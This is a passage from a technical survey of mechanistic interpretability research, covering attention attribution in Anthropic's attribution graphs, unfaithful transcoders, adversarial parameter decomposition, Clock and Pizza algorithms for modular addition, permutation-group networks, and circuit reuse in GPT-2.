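Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that frozen attention made many of their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that name.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trace the scores themselves back to features. If the stream at the attending position is a sum of features *i*, with activities *aᵢ* and directions *vᵢ*, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of features *j*, the score expands into

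$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, much as an interaction score corresponds to a pair of components. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which separates the contributions of heads that a single arrow would otherwise combine.

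In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only when calculating these heads' attention scores, and Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads between the two tokens, and they suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

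Their most telling case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. In both graphs, the paths led back to fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not explain the different answers. Different heads carried the information in each case. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones when calculating the attention scores was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The team did not find clear evidence, for either bananas or sums, that Haiku first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

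This method explains a head's attention scores, but how much attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token that scores 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, and half if the other token also scores 2. Many models also add position information directly when they compute the scores, so it never appears among the features in the residual stream. In the red car example, colour features would explain the meaning head's attention, but there might be no features that explain the position head's. Edges that pass through MLPs are also no longer linear, because to separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues took features from the residual stream at every layer instead of using transcoders.

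An explanation of one attention pattern can also suggest the wrong rule. Haiku's tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second token to the first. The head's feature pairs on individual examples were consistent with a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the team tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words and connects line breaks, so finding it in two graphs does not show that it had the same function in both.

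Attention attribution has spread to open tools. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But freezing attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work. Another option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made GPT-2's attention sparse, and 90% of the attribution then involved 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended positions.

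### When the replacement works differently

Even with attention explained, a graph built from transcoders describes the replacement model, and the original may reach the same output by another route. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example at Anthropic. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

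$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered the network's ReLU units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to this input and outputs a copy of it. The copy is correct because the network computes absolute values and the absolute value of 1 is 1. It also reduces the number of active features, since one replaces three. But the original network has no unit for that input and computes the output that the transcoder memorized.

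If the first input number rises slightly, the original raises only the first output, while the memorized feature raises the first three together. Olah therefore added a training penalty for mismatches in how the two respond to small changes, which largely removed the memorized feature. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, where neurons that help represent one feature also respond to others. Replacing a network one layer at a time also limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, because the transcoder has to reproduce the result of every step.

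Cross-layer transcoders weaken that constraint, since an early feature can write directly to later layers. Suppose feature A activates B, which activates C. The transcoder can let A produce both B and C, and the graph then has an arrow from A to C, although the original network goes through B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model that computes a logical formula with a known circuit.

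We can partly test how much this matters in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence that the graphs had assigned. They also made the same changes to the original model and to its local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An arrow is therefore a reasonable guide to nearby effects, but a long chain of arrows is less reliable.

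### Strength without a function

Bushnaq and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, have a more basic objection, which applies even to a graph of the original network's own parts. They argue that a full explanation should itself be a computational graph, a series of steps that anyone could carry out to get the output. Nobody can do that with an attribution graph alone, because its edges record how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them.

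Many attribution graphs, including theirs, calculate an edge as the source's activity times the slope of the target's response. Such edges would distinguish the first section's doubling and squaring units, whose slopes at an input of 2 are 2 and 4. But suppose the squaring unit also halves its result and adds 2. At an input of 2, both units then output 4 with a slope of 2, so two different functions get the same edge, 2 × 2 = 4. At an input of 4, they would output 8 and 10.

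Anthropic's edges avoid this ambiguity because the connections are made linear. On a given prompt, the edges into a feature add up to that feature's input. A new prompt, however, requires new attention patterns and error terms, which one can get only by running the original model.

Slopes can also give the wrong strength for an arrow. Suppose one feature gives a token an attention score of 10, while the only other token scores 0. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention, and a small change in its score would barely affect that. Multiplying the feature's activity by the slope therefore gives an estimated contribution of about 0.0005 to the attention weight, although removing the feature would cut the weight to a half. Bushnaq and colleagues warn of this effect in their own graphs but still consider them a useful picture of how information flows.

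### Decomposing the weights

Their alternative to transcoders is adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activity. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent detects one direction in the incoming activity (*V*) and writes to one direction in the outgoing activity (*U*). The subcomponents and a remainder term add up exactly to the original weights. The method keeps the original architecture, since any combination of these pieces is a set of weights that architecture could have had.

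A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, does not change the output. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at once.

The demanding requirement is that the output stay intact when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing one may change the output a lot, so both count as important. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table, with a made-up component for every training example. There are too many combinations to check, so the training procedure tries random ones and also searches adversarially for the most damaging ones.

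Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever in use, and about 205 mattered for a typical token.

The prompt "The princess lost" shows what the adversarial search adds. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The team first looked for a small graph that would preserve this prediction when everything outside it was switched off, and found one with six subcomponents. One path carried forward the information that "princess" is female, and another used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and the graph also worked for "The lady lost". But when the team used the adversarial search to choose which of the other subcomponents to remove, and by how much, the probability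 fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress the computations that favour other words.

A graph that had to withstand the adversarial search during pruning needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. So two outputs could have matching small graphs and still differ in most of the computation behind them. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, wherever researchers chose the components without an adversarial test. The larger graphs are also hard to compare. The graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents and shared 95 of them, at the same positions, with the graph for the princess. The two graphs are fairly similar by that count, but the prince's graph lacks the path that carries femaleness.

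The decomposition is only partly robust. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one was 0.83 (it is 0 for identical distributions), and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness to require, and they lack a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

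The graph also still leaves out the function that each arrow stands for. Supplying it would require describing how subcomponents combine at the network's nonlinear steps, such as the neurons' activation functions. The paper's first look at the MLPs suggests that these interactions may be simpler than they could have been, though it describes the evidence as far from definitive.

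## Modular addition: the same circular representation, two proposed algorithms

In a few small networks, most of them trained on arithmetic, researchers have worked out what nearly every part computes. A popular task is addition modulo *p*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, *p* is 12 and 8 + 6 = 2. There are only *p*² pairs to add, so researchers can run a network on all of them, and they know the mathematics of the task in advance.

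In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Their Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer. Model A is the same except that its attention is constant, so it gives both numbers equal weight. Both models learned the task, and both represent the numbers as points on circles. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that they add in different ways, Model B by an algorithm called the Clock and Model A by one called the Pizza. (The opening of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels.) If their conclusion is right, the two networks rely on the same kind of representation but have different mechanisms.

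### Two ways to add on a circle

A network first turns each number into a list of values called its embedding. After training, pairs of directions in the embedding trace out circles:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers sit in order as on a clock face, and with *k* = 5, consecutive numbers are five places apart. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

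The Clock adds the two angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found it earlier in a network like Model B. It requires multiplication, because the point at the combined angle has the coordinates

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb, \qquad \sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

Attention can supply the products, since a head multiplies the information it copies by weights that themselves depend on the input. The network then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer *c*, which gives the logit (the raw score) of that answer:

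$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.

The Pizza averages the two points instead, which needs no multiplication:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The network still has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for every *t*. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in Olah's toy network. The logit is then approximately

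$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the number 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The Clock adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies at 210°, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the Pizza gives the same answer, with a logit of 0.87 instead of 1.

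The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, the factor is 0, and all twelve candidate answers get a logit of 0. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint although their sums are different. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for all three pairs. When *p* is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network that uses the Pizza needs several circles because a pair that is almost opposite on one is usually closer together on another.

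### Measurements that separated the networks

To test for this weakness, Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except one circle and ran the networks again. Using only its most prominent circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. Model B's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

They also compared Model A's logits with the two formulas, over all 59³ combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula does fairly well because the two formulas share a factor. The correlation between them over all combinations is 0.90. Strongly correlated outputs are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm, even when the comparison covers every logit.

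Another measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly affects it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

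Finally, they compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two numbers' embeddings. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect, and the two gradients are identical. The Clock multiplies the two embeddings, so the gradient for *a* is the point on the circle for *c* − *b*, and the gradient for *b* is the point for *c* − *a*. The two gradients therefore differ unless *a* and *b* are equal.

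Gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B. Zhong and colleagues took Model B's low figure as a sign of the Clock, but exact multiplication would give an average of about 0, so Model B was apparently not a pure Clock either.

Both networks rely on circles, but their gradients distinguished the two algorithms, so some attributions can reveal which algorithm a network uses. That information is easily lost, for example by multiplying each gradient by the embedding, as many attribution graphs do with a component's activity. This gives each number in 8 + 6 = 2 a score of 1 in the Clock and 0.43 in the Pizza. Each number gets half the credit in both networks, so the profiles are identical once they are rescaled. The directions of the gradients reveal the difference, and Zhong and colleagues knew to compare them because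 they already had the Clock's formula and could see what it implied.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. Those with little attention mostly used the Pizza and those with a lot mostly used the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. But the architecture did not fully determine the algorithm. After several attempts, the team found a wide network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza. They suspect that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, so there are other algorithms that nobody in this dispute has fully described.

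### How one layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input to check that it doubles the angle. This confirms what the layer computes but doesn't explain how its hundreds of ReLU neurons compute it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do so in networks with constant attention.

In the network they studied most closely, nearly all of the 512 neurons each work mainly with one circle. A neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction from the centre, and it raises the logits of answers near twice that angle. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron tuned to 210° would raise the answer at 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2. A neuron tuned to the opposite direction, 30°, would also raise 2. The doubling matters because the midpoint can lie either in the direction of half the sum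 of the angles or in the opposite direction. For 1 + 9 = 10, half the sum is 150°, but the midpoint is at 330°. Doubling either angle gives 300°, the position of 10.

The preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over all directions:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

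Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The first factor is the neuron's response, and the second is its effect on answer *c*, in which the phase *φ* is doubled. Multiplying the integral by the midpoint's distance from the centre restores the Pizza algorithm's extra factor.

When Yip and colleagues ran the layer on every input, the sum of rectangles differed from the integral by only 3–5%, depending on the circle. They also proved upper limits on this error from the weights, without going through the inputs. These limits were much looser, at 48–70%, because the proof cannot yet account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. A limit below 100% still shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer.

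Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. The measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the circles in those 100 networks. Yip and colleagues argue that explanations that treat such layers as black boxes leave many details free to vary, making anomalous behaviour harder to detect.

They also resolved a puzzle about their main network, whose complete logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they isolated the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values, the Pizza formula fit better, with an *R*² of 0.99 against 0.85.

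The discrepancy comes from a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. On a 12-hour clock with the frequency doubled, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, while 2 and 8 both sit at 120°. The two pairs no longer share a midpoint, so the network can distinguish them. The extra signal adds most to the correct logit where the Pizza's factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at doubled frequencies in Model A too, but removing them only reduced its accuracy to 99.7%. A network can therefore double angles as the Pizza does and still produce logits that look like the Clock's.

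### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that networks with and without trainable attention have more in common than the Clock and Pizza algorithms suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

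On McCracken and colleagues' account, each circle gives an approximate version of such a clue. A neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. Numbers that are close on one circle are mostly scattered on another, so a handful of circles together make one answer score clearly higher than the rest. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way, in both kinds of transformer and in plain MLPs.

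Under this account, the Clock and the Pizza can still differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Their account covers both kinds of network by describing them more coarsely.

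Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. They start from the observation that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ′*), where *φ* and *φ′* are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. If the two phases are equal, then

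$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron on that circle then depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of *E*ₐ + *E*_b. All possible inputs form a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four quantities, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case includes the Clock, in which attention combines the angles before the MLP.

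Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong's team. For the circle they examined in each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the disc appeared in both networks. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In transformers with and without trainable attention, *a* and *b* had nearly the same position on the neuron's circle in most of these pairs. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the pair distributions for the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, which formed a torus.

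The two algorithms still differ despite these results. With a single circle on the 12-hour clock, one gives the correct answer to 1 + 7 a logit of 1, and the other gives it a logit of 0. But the results undermine the claim that ordinary attention has added the angles by the time the MLP starts, at least in the networks examined. This is a factual correction to the Clock account of Model B and would hold at any level of description.

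However, the evidence does not fully support the claim that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. In the paper's appendix, gradient symmetricity still separates them fairly well, although some networks overlap. The distance between their average scores was 0.77, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also receive a second-order term like the one the Clock would produce by multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity in these networks.

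A mostly Pizza-like network with some multiplication would also fit Model B's intermediate gradient score of 33%. Networks that share a disc in one layer can still use it differently afterward, just as networks that share a circle in their embeddings can. The 2025 description is probably enough for someone who wants to know how a network combines several circles, but it leaves out a difference Zhong and colleagues measured that matters for predicting which sums fail when only one circle remains.

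### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five cards have 120 permutations. Given two of them, *x* and *y*, the network must output the single permutation *z* that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Three teams studied this task in networks with one hidden layer and described the same kinds of neurons differently.

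Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix *ρ*(*x*) to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*), multiplies them, and gives each candidate *z* the logit

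$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If *z* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so this account is a generalization of the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of their main network. Using only that part of the logits reduced the network's loss (its prediction error) by 70%. The embeddings also consisted almost entirely of matrix entries from the same two representations.

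In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from 1×1 matrices that record whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. They argue instead that neurons track sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move the top card to the bottom.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to place *m*, and the second moves the card in place *m′* to the bottom. Together they move the top card to the bottom only if *m* and *m′* are the same place. One of Stander and colleagues' example neurons gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so the two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out the top card being at the bottom.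 If the neuron doesn't fire, the places may match or the sum may be negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect negative sums. With 25 combinations of card and final place, the network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. In more than 99% of the neurons, grouping the inputs by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. They also intervened on the five-card networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's values cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as cancellation would predict. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect mismatches in both directions, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict. Most of the evidence for the matrix account also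 fits the coset account, because neurons that track certain cosets automatically produce the patterns Chughtai and colleagues had seen.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices move a fixed set of points among themselves, just as a shuffle moves cards. For the most common representation, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each pair of points *b* and *b′* has its own neuron, or several that together do the same job, and the combined logit is

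$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[u^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

Here *u* is a direction that all the neurons share. When *z* is correct, the middle matrix is the identity, so the first factor is the overlap of *b* and *b′*. The overlap is largest when the two points are the same, but then the ReLU factor is zero, so only pairs with less overlap contribute. Because of the minus sign, less overlap means a higher logit.

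A single set of neuron weights has this form exactly when it fits both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Neither earlier team had shown how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The more frequently learned one needs 25 neurons, and the other needs 100 because its smallest set of points has ten members.

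### Judging the accounts by what they prove

To test explanations without relying on how convincing they sound, Wu and colleagues turn each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the trained network. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit in the idealized network, and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must get that input right. The share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

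A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the program measures the discrepancy from the real weights. Checking with a good explanation should also be faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealized network treats every pair equivalently, so one run is enough to check it. One explanation then covers every certified output, so the test partly resembles ARC's proposed criterion for outputs arising in the same way.

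They applied the test to 100 networks trained on five cards:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| The same account, only networks it fits | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for roughly half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that their account fitted 55 of them, for which the guarantee averaged 91.7%. In the other 45, either the direction *u* varied between neurons or some pairs of points had no neuron.

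The coset account did not yield a useful guarantee in any network. It requires a neuron's two values to cancel when the places match, but it does not specify how large their sum must be otherwise, so the program had to assume the worst case for everything the account left unspecified. The matrix account did not yield a useful guarantee either, because it does not explain how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices.

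A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The coset account's observations about individual neurons are accurate, and translating it more skilfully into a program might have produced a higher guarantee. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, and it is harder to obtain by accident than a successful intervention. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, the results went in the same direction as before.

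All 100 networks had neurons that fitted both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Comparing individual neurons would have grouped all the networks together, although in 45 of them the neurons did not combine as Wu and colleagues had described. The team discovered the difference only because their proofs failed.

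## Attention heads that stay important while their work changes

Wu and colleagues could check their explanation against the weights of a small network, but researchers who study language models rarely can. They usually compare the lists of heads and connections that matter for two tasks, or for one task before and after further training. In several studies, they have also intervened on the heads that appear in both lists to test whether those heads do the same work in each case.

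### When both names repeat

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for the name task mentioned earlier, in which John and Mary go to a shop and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in 2022. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, it carries out a short algorithm that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads read this signal and make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to, so the model outputs "Mary".

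The algorithm discards every repeated name, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. A harder version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right answer the most frequent name. GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary". On average, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.48 on the original prompts, by 2.12 with "Mary" twice and by 1.23 with "Mary" three times. If these two names were the only possible words, those differences would give the right name a probability of about 97%, 89% and 77%.

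When Nainani and colleagues ran the published circuit alone on the new prompts, it did even better than the full model, with differences of 2.72 and 3.17. This was an artefact of the test, which replaces the activity on all paths outside the circuit with averages. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path into the heads that detect repetition, so the averages erased the repetition of "Mary" and left only "John" to suppress. In the full model, the repetition of both names reaches those heads.

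A new search for the circuits behind the longer prompts found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections. It added only connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 when the name occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. These circuits reproduced just over three quarters of the full model's logit difference. With "Mary" twice, one inhibition head attends almost equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", while two others still attend mostly to "John". An earlier head attends to whichever name came first in the prompt, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

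Nainani and colleagues conclude that the heads keep their original functions. Their interventions support this, although several heads in the full model, including the name movers, distributed their attention differently on the new prompts. The model also reaches the answer somewhat differently, because the heads suppress one name on the original prompts but both on the new ones, where the answer depends on which name they suppress more.

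The list of important heads is the same for all three kinds of prompt, so it would not show this change. The lists of connections do differ, with overlaps of 92% and 85%, but only because Nainani and colleagues recorded the word from which each connection started. The repeated "Mary" feeds heads that already receive input from the repeated "John", so a graph that merged the positions would look the same. The sign of the effect also matters, because the signal from "John" supports the right answer and the signal from "Mary" works against it.

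This is a 2024 result about a 2019 model, and later work has cast doubt on whether the task has a single circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* discusses work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families, which suggests systematic differences between prompt templates.

### The same heads for names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with questions about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on these questions, and first confirmed that the larger model has much the same circuit for the name task. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were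 important for both.

In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before and mover heads copy a word from the prompt, but the steps in between differ. The repeated word in the name task is the name to avoid, while in the colour task it is "pencil", the object whose colour the model should copy. In the colour task, three heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers pass this information on. They take the place of the name task's three inhibition heads and its negative mover head, which directly lowers the probability of the repeated name. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at about 50%, the model's normal level.

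The heads that detect repetition therefore help to rule a word out in the first task and to pick one out in the second. Disrupting them hurts performance on both, so the heads would appear to match across tasks even if each head's score were signed. The difference appears only in the next step, where their signal goes to inhibition heads in the first task and to content gatherers in the second.

The inhibition heads were also active during the colour task. They attended to both right and wrong colours, so their signal didn't help, and disrupting it slightly improved the model's answers. Merullo and colleagues repaired the circuit by forcing the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

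The experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Better evidence is that the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit. Adjusting only the inhibition heads, which affect the answer mainly through the mover heads, raised accuracy to 81.5%.

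Circuits may overlap partly because they all have to produce an answer. Merullo and colleagues also examined prompts such as "The capital of France is", where the model has to recall the answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Only a quarter of the components in this circuit also belonged to the name and colour circuits, but four of its seven mover heads did. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of symbolic and verbal prompts. Both kinds require a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might handle the answer and not the reasoning before it. The paper treats the 2023 and 2024 studies as evidence that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming that it will or won't occur in a new setting.

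Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The name and colour tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's top ten heads for names also acted as mover heads on the colour task, where they were less important. Comparing heads one by one would suggest that XL uses a different mechanism for each task, although the heads' functions look very similar.

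### Whether one circuit can do another's job

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, asked how well overlap captures the similarity of two tasks' mechanisms. Their alternative is to take the circuit for one task, run it on the other task's prompts and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Let *b* be the full model's score on normal prompts, *b′* its score on corrupted prompts, and *m* the score of the circuit when everything outside it carries corrupted activity. The circuit's faithfulness is then

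$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

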